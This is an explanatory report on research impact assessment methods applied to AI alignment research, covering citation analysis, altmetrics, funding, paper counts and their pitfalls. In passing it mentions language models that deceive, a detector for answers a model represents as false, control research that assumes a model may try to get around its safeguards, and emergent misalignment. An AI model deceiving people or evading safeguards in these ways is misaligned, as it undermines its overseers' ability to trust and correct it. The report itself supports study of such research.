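# Research impact assessment methods applied to AI alignment research

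## What research impact assessment is, and what alignment research looks like

Research impact assessment is the practice of finding out how research has affected other researchers and the wider world. Governments, charities and universities carry it out, usually because funders want to know what their money achieved. Some assessors count citations or estimate economic returns. Others follow a project from its grant to its eventual users, write case studies, or ask a panel of experts to judge the work. Many of the worked examples come from health research.

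Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, especially systems capable of serious harm. Funders now commit hundreds of millions of dollars a year to it and to related work. They have the same reasons as a health ministry to ask what their funding achieves, but alignment research differs from medical research in ways that affect which established assessment methods they can use.

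Early analysts of research impact mostly counted publications, citations and grants, and funders later began to ask about effects outside universities, according to *ISRIA statement* (Adam, Ovseiko and colleagues, 2018). Its guidelines come from a school for research assessors that more than 450 people from 34 countries attended between 2013 and 2017. For the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades research at UK universities, the English funding council defined impact as "any effect on, change or benefit to the economy, society, culture, public policy" and several other things beyond academia. *Measuring research* (Guthrie, Wamae and colleagues, 2013) attributes the growing demand for such assessments to fiscal austerity and to pressure on governments to account for public money.

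The OECD, the intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, warns that research evaluation now takes too much of researchers' time. It recommends evaluation only where the assessor has a clearly defined purpose and a less burdensome process would not be enough.

### The basic terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose a university group builds a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers that the model represents as false.

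An *output* is what research produces, such as the paper that describes the detector and the code that runs it. An *outcome* is a change among those who use the research, as when an AI company adds the detector to the tests it runs before releasing a model. *Impact* is the resulting effect on the world outside research. For instance, fewer people follow dangerous medical advice because the company caught a deceptive model and retrained it. Assessors draw these lines differently. Under the REF wording, the company's new testing procedure could already count as impact, so anyone comparing two assessments should check how each assessor defined the word. Most definitions allow avoided harm to count as impact. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, says the changes that research brings about may "create positive benefits or avoid harm".

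*Attribution* is the claim that research caused an effect by itself, for example that the detector alone exposed the deceptive model and no other test would have. *Contribution* is the weaker claim that the research was one of several causes that mattered, for example that the detector and two other tests together persuaded the company to retrain. *Research Forum Evaluation Guidelines* gives a funding example, in which a grantee later wins grants elsewhere and the assessor has to ask how much the first grant helped.

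The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the research. If a rival group would have published an equally good detector six months later, the assessor should credit the first group's work with six months of earlier use, not with everything the detector does from then on. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every statement about it is an estimate.

A *proxy* is something measurable used in place of the effect one cares about, such as citations to the detector paper instead of its usefulness to companies. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people gain by raising it. If a funder pays groups according to their detectors' scores on one public test, the groups will tune their detectors to that test, and the scores will stop predicting how well the detectors work on new models. This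 has already happened to publication counts, if the OECD is right that overuse of publication and citation metrics has created a culture in which researchers put quantity ahead of quality. Adam and colleagues list excessive self-citation as another side effect.

### Four purposes, and why they call for different methods

Adam and colleagues sort the reasons for assessing research into four categories, each with an example: advocacy, accountability, allocation and analysis. Analysis mostly means learning how research produces effects.

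Research impact assessments are used for advocacy, accountability, allocation and learning. For advocacy, UK analysts have estimated the economic return on medical research, which gives ministers a figure they can use to argue for funding. For accountability, Australia evaluates university research nationally so that taxpayers can see what they paid for. Assessments used for allocation move money directly. Non-academic impact carried a 20% weight in the UK's 2014 REF, which helped distribute about £1.6 billion a year, so roughly £320 million a year depended on it. For learning, the Retrosight studies followed individual health projects over 10 to 20 years to see which features of projects and teams were associated with later benefit. One lesson was that it helps to involve people outside academia during the research.

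A funder might support twelve alignment groups, including the one with the detector. To persuade other donors that alignment research can matter, it needs only one well-documented account of the detector, provided nobody presents it as typical. The same account is nearly useless for dividing next year's budget, which requires comparable evidence on all twelve groups, gathered at the same time. The funder also has to expect every group to present itself well, and to decide who deserves credit for what. Research to Action, a website on the use of research, makes the general point that attribution and contribution matter for accountability and allocation, while recognizing the many inputs behind an effect matters less for advocacy.

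A funder that wants to learn from an assessment may learn the most from groups that failed, but only if their members are willing to talk about what went wrong. They are less likely to do so when their next grant depends on the conversation. Adam and colleagues therefore advise assessors to tell researchers plainly whether their answers could affect future funding.

Evaluations can also be *summative*, judging past performance, or *formative*, looking forward and aiming to improve the work. Guthrie and colleagues saw assessors moving from purely summative exercises toward formative ones. The two can share data, but a funder that promises a formative exercise and then uses it to cut budgets will get worse data the next time.

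### Choices that come before any method

Before picking a method, an assessor has to choose the unit to assess: a paper, a project, a group or an agenda. An agenda is a line of alignment research with a shared aim and method, which one or more groups pursue. Small units make the counterfactual easier to think about, since the assessor can ask what would have happened without one particular paper. But they misrepresent research in which most attempts fail and a few succeed. A UK government report on evaluating research and innovation lists this skewness of impact among the standard difficulties. In such a portfolio, the typical project is a poor guide to the value of the whole, and a group with one famous result may have been skilled or lucky. When the unit is an agenda, a negative result can count as progress, because other groups learn from it where not to look. However, credit then belongs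 to people in several organizations, and the funder of any one of them can claim only a share.

The *time window* is the second choice. Retrosight's window of 10 to 20 years gave treatments time to reach patients. A two-year window favors work that people can adopt at once, such as a testing tool, over theory. The usual remedy for delayed effects, which also appears in the UK government report, is to use lead indicators, or early signals of future impact. An assessor who relies on them doesn't have to wait as long, but does have to show that they predict later impact.

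An assessor also has to choose a *standard of proof*. They might accept a researcher's own statement that a company uses the detector, insist on confirmation from the company, or ask for evidence that the company would have done something worse without it. Adam and colleagues recommend triangulation, which means gathering different kinds of evidence from different sources and trusting a finding when they agree. This works best if the sources are independent. Three interviews with people who heard about the detector from the same colleague amount to one source. The right standard depends on which mistake would do more harm. When the assessment affects funding, a false success draws money away from better work, whereas an assessor who is trying to learn loses little by following up a weakly supported lead.

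### Who does alignment research, and who pays

Alignment researchers do quite different kinds of work. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained model produce its behavior. Others develop training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer. Scalable oversight researchers study how people can supervise a system whose output they cannot check unaided. AI control researchers assume that a model may be trying to get around its safeguards, and design procedures for getting useful work from it anyway. A smaller group works on the mathematical theory of agents.

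Some of these people work at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others work at nonprofits like Redwood Research, in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or in government, notably at the UK's AI Security Institute. Training programs bring in newcomers. The best known, MATS, places them with experienced mentors.

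Most published figures describe "AI safety", which also includes protection against misuse and sometimes policy. By one estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and some 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical questions. The technical figure adds up the staff of about 70 organizations, so it misses academics who do the work without using the label. It may also miscount the organizations it includes, since it lists 10 people at the Berkeley center, where a member counted about 18. A broader definition could add the teams that adjust models' behavior after initial training, which may employ more than 500 people across the industry, but people disagree about whether their work is alignment research or ordinary product development. The field is small by any of these counts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety.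 Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, guessed that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

The companies pay their own researchers. Outside the companies, most of the publicly visible funding comes from philanthropy, much of it from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

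Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 giving listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an organization that also makes grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, moved $60 million that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $35 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. Some of the digest's figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

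Public and industry funding is smaller. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists 11 grantees who shared more than $5 million.

Public records understate the spending. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's grants database omitted a $160 million grant from July 2026 and another of more than $70 million. Funders also overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. If each of them reports the group's results as its own, the total credit will exceed what the group achieved.

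This makes allocation the most pressing purpose of impact assessment. A Coefficient Giving employee told applicants in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

### Where the research appears, and how fast it has grown

Alignment researchers publish at the large machine learning conferences, which serve the role that journals do in medicine. They also post preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), publish company reports, and routinely present results on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), an online post about the size of the field, cited an analysis that found fewer than 20 new preprints and Alignment Forum posts a year in 2017 and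 more than 400 in 2022, with posts growing much faster than preprints.

The most complete count of conference papers, made in 2026, covers the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. A language model classified all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
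|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) come next, with just under 300 each. Much of the work on these last two topics concerns misuse or reliability more than alignment, so an assessor of alignment research would exclude some of the 2,328 papers.

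The conference count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints that never reached one of the three conferences, company reports and forum posts, and it doesn't rate how much each paper bears on serious harm. It includes only nine papers on AI control from 2019 to 2026, while a survey of the field that also covered preprints and forum posts listed 22 pieces of work on control for 2025 alone. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe a similar limit in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They drew their 383 papers mainly from two academic databases, and they warn that a good part of the field appears on preprint servers, in company research and on forums.

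In the conference count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, which is far too few to explain the drop. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers whom safety funders don't support, so a funder who claims the field's growth as its own achievement would have to show that those researchers would not have entered the field without it.

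### Four features that test every method

Alignment research is a small field. An agenda may consist of only a few dozen pieces of work, so a single paper can change an average substantially. The people competent to judge an agenda are likely to know its authors or compete with them for money from the same few funders.

Alignment research also moves fast. About nine in ten of the conference papers in the table date from 2024 or later, and a Retrosight study with a 20-year window would begin long before most of the field existed. Whole agendas can appear within a year. Emergent misalignment, for example, is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, and researchers had produced at least 17 pieces of work on it by the end of 2025. An assessor who waits for final effects will report on agendas that researchers have already left or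 changed.

Some alignment research is unpublished. A company can develop a technique and keep it private, or use one from a public paper without disclosing it, and neither appears in citation records.

Alignment research also aims to prevent harm, so if the detector in the invented case works, its effect is that some harm doesn't happen. Vaccine research has the same aim, but researchers can compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Assessors have no observed rate for the most serious harms that concern alignment researchers, so they can't measure a reduction.

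## Counting publications and citations

The easiest way to assess a body of research is to count its papers and the citations they receive, a practice known as *bibliometrics*. An assessor can do this from public databases, without interviewing anyone or learning what AI companies do in private. However, a citation shows only that another researcher referred to the paper. Citation counts are a proxy for influence among researchers, and an assessor needs other evidence to show that the research reduced harm.

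### How to carry out a citation analysis

The assessor starts by deciding which papers belong to the field. They can search titles and abstracts for keywords, have a person or a language model classify each paper, or use an algorithm to group papers that cite each other. They then collect records from a database such as Web of Science, Scopus or Google Scholar. These databases cover different publications, so a paper's citation count can differ quite a lot between them.

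The assessor also has to choose a citation window, because a paper from 2022 has had more time to collect citations than one from 2025. The assessor might count only the citations each paper received within two years of publication. A short window makes it possible to include recent work, but it penalizes papers that other researchers take up slowly.

Raw counts also depend on the field. Mathematicians tend to cite fewer papers than biologists, so a good mathematics paper may have fewer citations than an ordinary biology paper. *Field normalization* corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for a *reference set* of papers from the same field and year. Finally, the assessor compares the result with, for example, those of other groups working on the same problem or the same group's record a few years earlier.

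Assessors mostly use these measures:

- The *field-normalized citation score* of a paper is c / e, where c is the paper's citations and e is the average in its reference set. For a group with n papers, the score is the mean: (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) / n. A score of 1 is average for the field.
- The *top-10% share* is the number of a group's papers that rank among the most cited 10% of their field and year, divided by n.
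- The *h-index* is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the lie detector paper from the earlier example, which is interpretability research, has 120 citations. It scores 4 if the assessor compares it with all machine learning papers of its year, which average 30 citations, and 2 if the assessor compares it with interpretability papers of that year, which average 60. The group's four other papers from the same year have 45, 12, 6 and 3 citations.

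| Citations | Score if the average is 30 | Score if the average is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| **Mean** | **1.24** | **0.62** |

With the same papers and citations, the group is 24% above average by one standard and 38% below it by the other. If a paper needs 70 citations to enter the top 10% of the broad set and 150 to enter that of the narrow set, the group's top-10% share is 20% in the broad set and zero in the narrow one. Removing the detector paper alone lowers the group's mean from 1.24 to 0.55.

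The h-index is 4 in both cases, because four papers have at least 4 citations each but the fifth has only 3. It would still be 4 if the detector paper had 1,000 citations. The h-index doesn't use a reference set, so it doesn't adjust for field or age. It also favors people with long careers, because it can never fall. This makes it a poor fit for alignment research, where many people are newcomers.

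### How well citations match expert judgment

The best evidence on whether citation measures could replace peer review comes from the UK, where expert panels grade research papers for the Research Excellence Framework (REF). *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015) concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant, expert judgement", partly because researchers can game them and partly because of the English funding council HEFCE's statistical comparison of metrics with panel grades.

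HEFCE's supplement *The Metric Tide* (2015) compared 15 measures, including citation counts and field-normalized citations, with REF panel grades for 149,670 papers and other outputs, 78% of those submitted. It tested how well each measure predicted which outputs the panels had given four stars, the top grade. Even in the best case, one in four predictions was a false positive. Agreement with the panels' grades was weaker for recent papers on nearly every measure, especially citation counts.

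Correlations between the measures and the panels' grades were only about 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, Traag and Waltman (2018) argued that correlations for single papers are the wrong test, because the REF grades universities and errors about single papers can cancel out when averaged over many papers. They therefore compared, for each university in each field, the share of its papers that the panels had given four stars with its top-10% share, normalized within about 4,000 narrow fields that an algorithm had built from citation links.

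At that level the correlation was above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, physics (0.86), chemistry and public health. If the REF had used citations instead of panels in physics, the share of four-star papers would have changed by less than about 3 percentage points at half of the universities. That change is small, since panels gave four stars to about 30% of papers overall, and it may be about as large as the difference between two panels grading the same papers. Traag and Waltman simulated the second panel because nobody has published grades for individual papers.

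The agreement varies by field and by method of analysis. Several other fields had correlations of about 0.7, and mathematics had only 0.39. Elsevier, the publisher, had analyzed the same REF results and found correlations of about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine. For one of these fields, Traag and Waltman found 0.86. They think the gap arose mainly because Elsevier counted everything a university published, whereas they counted only what it submitted to the REF. Elsevier also used a different database and assigned papers to fields by journal.

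Some published correlations between citations and expert panel ratings are high only because universities differ in size. Traag and Waltman show that two unrelated sets of random numbers can correlate at 0.7 to 0.8 once both are multiplied by institution size. In mathematics, the correlation between citations and panel ratings rises from 0.39 to 0.96 when they compare total numbers of top papers instead of shares. A reported correlation of 0.9 may therefore partly reflect institution size if it is based on totals.

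The h-index does worse. Earlier studies that Traag and Waltman reviewed found that the h-indexes of university departments did not predict the 2014 REF grades well enough to be useful. For the 2008 exercise, the h-index and total citations correlated with panel scores at about 0.7 in pharmacy and about 0.4 in library science, but negatively in anthropology.

These studies are less reassuring for alignment research. Their favorable results depend on errors canceling out across many papers, and an alignment group may have only ten. One paper then changes the group's top-10% share by ten percentage points, more than three times the typical gap between citation-based and panel-based results in physics. For most alignment groups, the per-paper correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 better indicate how far citations can stand in for expert judgment. An agenda with hundreds of papers, such as interpretability,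 is closer to the case that Traag and Waltman tested.

Both studies also used grades for the originality, significance and rigor of the research itself. The REF graded effects outside academia separately, using case studies, which Wilsdon and colleagues found that quantitative indicators could not replace. Even if citation counts correlated perfectly with the panels' grades for research quality, they would not show whether the research had prevented any harm.

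### The Leiden Manifesto and the San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment is one of the two best-known sets of rules for using citation measures. A group of journal editors and publishers began it at a cell biology meeting in 2012 and published it the next year. Its main rule is that assessors should not use the journal impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles), or any other journal-level measure, to judge a single article or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund. Under the declaration, funders should also state their criteria, give more weight to a paper's content than to where it appeared, and consider outputs such as datasets and software. By July 2015, more than 570 organizations and 12,300 individuals had signed it, according to Wilsdon and colleagues.

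Few alignment researchers publish in journals, but assessors can still make the mistake of judging papers by where they appeared, for example by counting a group's acceptances at NeurIPS. Software matters as well, because an alignment group's most useful output may be a testing tool that other researchers run without citing.

In 2015, Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters and three colleagues published the Leiden Manifesto, which sets out ten principles for assessing research. Quantitative measures should support expert judgment, and assessors should judge individual researchers by reading their work. Assessors should account for differences between fields, protect research that matters locally, and keep their data and methods open and simple enough for the people they assess to check. They should avoid false precision, such as ranking two groups on a difference in the third decimal place. They should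 also expect measures to change how researchers behave, and revise the measures regularly.

The remaining principle, measuring performance against a group's own mission, is the hardest to satisfy with citations. A group whose mission is to help AI companies catch deceptive models could succeed completely by building one tool that three companies use and few academics cite.

### How many papers there are depends on who counts

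The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, publishes the broadest figures on AI safety research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, which averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for all AI articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, which averaged 28 citations each, again compared with 16 for all AI articles. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in both periods.

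The data are weak evidence that safety research is unusually influential, or that its lead is shrinking, although the ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.75. The averages mix articles of different ages, and the newer edition replaced the oldest year with one whose articles had had little time to collect citations. ETO also defines safety research very broadly. The prominent clusters it found include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, and the high average may owe more to those topics than to alignment research.

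ETO calls its figures estimates and warns that its classifier produces false positives. Changes in the underlying data may also affect the figures. The two editions have five of their six years in common, yet the share of articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30%. If the new year alone caused that drop, only about 15% of the 2023 articles would have had American authors (a rough calculation from ETO's totals and growth rates), which is implausible for a country that leads the field.

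*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) draws narrower boundaries, starting from citation clusters. Toner and Acharya used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters, cut these to 13 by reading titles, and kept eight in which at least 40% of a random sample of papers seemed relevant. The largest held 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial attacks on models and defenses against them. Between the analysis and its publication, an update to the underlying map of science changed all eight clusters. Toner and Acharya could match each one with a similar new cluster, but such an update can change scores normalized within clusters even without new citations.

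Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for 216 keywords and had a language model check each match. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had language models classify every paper from ten conferences, and counted only work on highly capable systems and severe risks as safety. The table also includes the 2026 count of conference papers used for the growth figures in the previous section.

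| Count | Period | What the analysts searched | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | up to 2021 | citation clusters in three areas | 15,197 | not given | – |
| ETO, older edition | 2017–2022 | a very large database of articles | about 30,000 | about 1.5 million (implied) | 2% |
| ETO, newer edition | 2018–2023 | the same database | about 45,000 | over 2 million (implied) | 2% |
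| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | twelve conferences | 2,874, plus 609 that also cover ethics | 102,329 | 2.8% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | ten conferences | 2,182 | 69,290 | 3.1% |
| 2026 conference count | 2019–2026 | three conferences | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The largest count is about twenty times the smallest, but the shares all lie between 2% and about 4%. The shares are similar mostly by coincidence, because the analysts counted different papers and divided by different totals. ETO's total includes AI articles of every kind, while the 2026 total includes only papers from three selective machine learning conferences, where safety research may be more common.

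Silva and Oduro compared their definition of safety with Roytburg and Miller's, using papers that both teams had classified. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27.3% as safety. They put 31.0% under reliability and 32.1% under general machine learning, including reinforcement learning papers that use words like "conservative" in a technical sense. Most of the rest went to ethics. Neither team made an error, since Roytburg and Miller had deliberately included robustness and explainability.

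The boundary also determines whose harm an assessor looks at. Silva and Oduro adopted the narrow definition to criticize it. They found that none of their 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, and that research on racial bias fell under ethics. They acknowledge that their definitions partly produced the second result, so they also checked the papers' own wording. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

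An assessor of alignment research should publish the rule for including papers along with the list, and have someone else apply the rule to a sample. If that person selects very different papers, any average or ranking built on the list will be unreliable.

### Choosing a reference set for alignment research

Roytburg and Miller also found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same group. The figure was significantly lower when they shuffled the group labels at random.

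They measured co-authorship and left citations out, partly because they consider citation data noisy, so the 83.1% is only indirect evidence about how to normalize citations. But people who rarely write together may also cite different work, which would give safety and ethics papers different average citation counts. An assessor who normalizes alignment papers against a pool that includes fairness research, as ETO's does, would then divide by an average that fits neither group. Assessors can test this by computing the two averages separately, and should pool the papers only if the averages are close.

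A close-knit field also causes problems when an algorithm builds the reference sets from citation links, as in Traag and Waltman's analysis. If alignment researchers mostly cite one another, the algorithm is likely to place them in a field of their own. The average score within any field is 1 by definition, so normalized scores can rank alignment papers against each other but can't show whether the field influenced anyone outside it. An assessor can look for that influence by counting citations from papers outside the field.

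No single reference set is correct, so the best an assessor can do is compute each score against at least one broad and one narrow set and report both. If a group scores above average against both, the finding is fairly reliable. If it scores above average against one and below average against the other, like the invented group earlier, the citations don't establish whether it is above average.

### Where the counts fail

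Most alignment papers are recent, and HEFCE's results suggest that citations match expert opinion least well for recent work. Normalizing by year only partly helps, because a January paper has had much more time to be cited than a December one, which is a large advantage in a field that changes this fast. Comparing papers from the same quarter is better, but their citation counts are still small. If papers from one quarter average two citations, one extra citation raises a paper's normalized score by 0.5.

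Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. The 2026 conference count found far more papers on interpretability than on AI control, which had only nine. A good control paper has few potential citers at these conferences, so it will look weak next to interpretability papers. Normalizing within control doesn't help, because one highly cited paper among nine would dominate the average, and the top 10% of nine papers is less than one paper. A funder who rewarded citations would also encourage researchers to leave control for interpretability, regardless of which did more to reduce risk.

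Citation data mostly omit forum posts and private company work, and some counts also omit public papers. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and ETO omits articles published only in Chinese. The gaps are unlikely to be random. HEFCE found that even in fields with good coverage, panels gave four stars to outputs without citation data at a significantly different rate than to the rest. It warned assessors not to assume that the missing work is of the same quality. In alignment research, the missing work includes much of the research on control, so an assessor who relies on conference papers will misjudge that agenda in particular.

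Language models now do most of the sorting, and they are better at some of it than others. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat a sample of their classifications. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep in a first screening, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also gave the same answer 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was at least an equal goal of the paper, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers met that criterion, so much of the agreement could have been due to chance. One of the two researchers reviewed 34 cases in which the models disagreed on that label and sided with the main model in 29. Nobody checked the cases in which the models agreed, where both could have made the same mistake.

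How much a paper bears on serious harm matters more for an assessment of alignment research, but language models are worse at judging it. Researchers considered scoring each paper in the 2026 conference count for its relevance to existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. They left the score out because they found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed with each other. An assessor can use a model to find papers about safety, but will need experts to judge which of them matter.

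Finally, a citation doesn't show whether anyone checked the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study reported in July 2026. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication of its central claim, an outside audit or an external red-team study. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing any such check is 0 to 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is still under way.

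The result is also easy to over-read. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because other researchers usually attempt one after it appears. The pilot is better evidence that authors seldom have their claims checked before publication than that nobody checks them afterwards. To find out whether anyone checks them afterwards, an assessor has to read the papers that cite a result and sort them by whether they repeat the experiment, build on the method, dispute the finding, or mention it in a list of related work. For an agenda of a few dozen papers, this may take a week or two. A funder would learn more from two successful replications among 120 citations than from the score of 2 or 4.

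## Counting attention on forums, blogs and social media

Assessors who want a faster or broader measure than citations can count social media posts, news stories, blog posts, downloads and forum votes. Researchers call these counts *altmetrics*, short for alternative metrics.

Priem, Taraborelli and colleagues (2011) argued for these measures in *altmetrics*, a manifesto they first posted in October 2010. They argued that a work's first citation can take years, and that citations miss effects outside universities as well as influential work that nobody cites. Online activity leaves traces within days or weeks. They also expected altmetrics to be hard to manipulate, because a mature system could compare many sources and detect fraud statistically. They left open whether the counts reflect impact or "just empty buzz", and proposed comparing them with citations and expert evaluations to find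 out.

### How the Altmetric Attention Score works

The best-known composite measure is the Altmetric Attention Score, from a company called Altmetric. Its software looks for online mentions of a paper, multiplies the number of mentions from each kind of source by a weight, and adds the results. *The 20 most influential papers produced in the past decade*, a study of spinal journals, lists the weights:

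| Source | Points per mention |
|---|---|
| News story | 8 |
| Blog post | 5 |
| Policy document, patent or Wikipedia article | 3 |
| Peer review site or course syllabus | 1 |
| Post on X, Facebook or Reddit, or YouTube video | 0.25 |

Suppose two news outlets, three bloggers and one government report mention the lie detector paper from the earlier example, and 200 people link to it on X. The score is 2 × 8 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 3 + 200 × 0.25 = 84. The score doesn't depend on whether an AI company uses the detector.

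The University of Adelaide's *Attention Score* explains that Altmetric counts only one mention per person per source in its score, and gives more weight to a doctor who shares a paper with other doctors than to a journal account that posts links automatically. Altmetric also limits how many points some sources can add. Under its older published rules, ten patents from the same jurisdiction still added only 3 points.

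Outsiders can't reproduce Altmetric's scores from its listed weights. Davis (2021), in *Unpacking The Altmetric Black Box*, checked a medical article with one blog mention and 25 tweets. The listed weights gave a score of 11, and the weights listed until that March gave 30, but Altmetric displayed 25. Altmetric replied in *A ‘no update’ update* that a tweet can be worth from 0.25 to just over 1, depending on factors such as how often the person shares papers from the same website. The invented detector paper could therefore score anywhere from 84 to more than 234 with the same mentions.

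The weights are also hard to justify. The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), a blog about academic publishing, asked why a news story should be worth 8 points and not 3, 10 or 15. Altmetric describes the score as a measure of attention, not quality, and advises users to compare papers only within a discipline.

### How altmetrics compare with citations

The manifesto's first proposed test was a comparison with citations. Bornmann (2014), in *Alternative metrics in scientometrics*, pooled the correlations from earlier studies. Mendeley and CiteULike are reference managers, which researchers use to save papers.

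| Source | Pooled correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.003 |
| Blogs | 0.12 |
| CiteULike | 0.23 |
| Mendeley | 0.51 |

Bornmann concluded that the more researchers dominate a platform, the more closely its counts follow citations. The near-zero correlation for Twitter could mean either that tweets capture influence on people who don't write papers or that they are mostly noise. The pooled numbers are rough because they combine different fields and years, and because several of the studies analyzed the same papers. However, Bornmann notes that the large studies all pointed in the same direction, so the ranking of the sources is more reliable than the exact figures.

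The results weaken the manifesto's claim that these sources provide evidence quickly. According to studies that Bornmann reviewed, about 40% of the tweets that link to a paper appear within a week of its publication, whereas saves in reference managers take several months to accumulate. Tweets are therefore the quickest source, but they have almost no relationship with citations, while saves have the strongest. The Attention Score doesn't include saves, as *The Altmetric Score is Now the Altmetric Attention Score* explains. Digital Science, which owns Altmetric, published that explanation.

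These correlations come from studies available by early 2014, and Twitter has changed a lot since then. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it X, and in 2023 the company began charging for data that researchers had collected for free. Altmetric still tracks X. According to Kidambi's article *Since Twitter became X…*, on Altmetric's website, the share of papers with at least one post stayed near 25% from 2015 to 2022 and fell to 20% in 2023. The article's other figures are less dependable, since it puts the volume in early 2024 at almost 500,000 posts a week in one place and more than 2 million in another.

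Many researchers also moved to Bluesky, a similar platform, after the US election of November 2024. Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas (2025), in *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump*, followed 14,497 papers from seven journals between January 2024 and March 2025. Over the whole period, far more users mentioned the papers on X than on Bluesky, but from November 2024 Bluesky supplied 65% of these users for one information science journal and 56% for another. Their own search found Bluesky mentions for 92% of the papers in *Nature*, while Altmetric had them for only 51%, perhaps partly because it began tracking Bluesky only in December 2024.

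An alignment paper from 2022 and one from 2025 had different audiences on different platforms, so an assessor shouldn't compare their attention totals and should report X and Bluesky counts separately.

### Karma on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Altmetric tracks attention to papers and datasets, so it is poorly suited to alignment research, some of which exists only as forum posts. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered alignment texts from many sources, including 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints. They found that theoretical research tends to appear on the forum and applied research as preprints.

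The three-to-one ratio of posts to preprints is misleading because the original list missed many recent preprints. A classifier trained to find more added 4,621, but it was only moderately accurate (0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so some of the additions are probably not alignment research. The dataset also ends in 2022, before the rapid growth in conference papers. It still supports the narrower conclusion that an assessor who ignores the forums will miss much of the theory.

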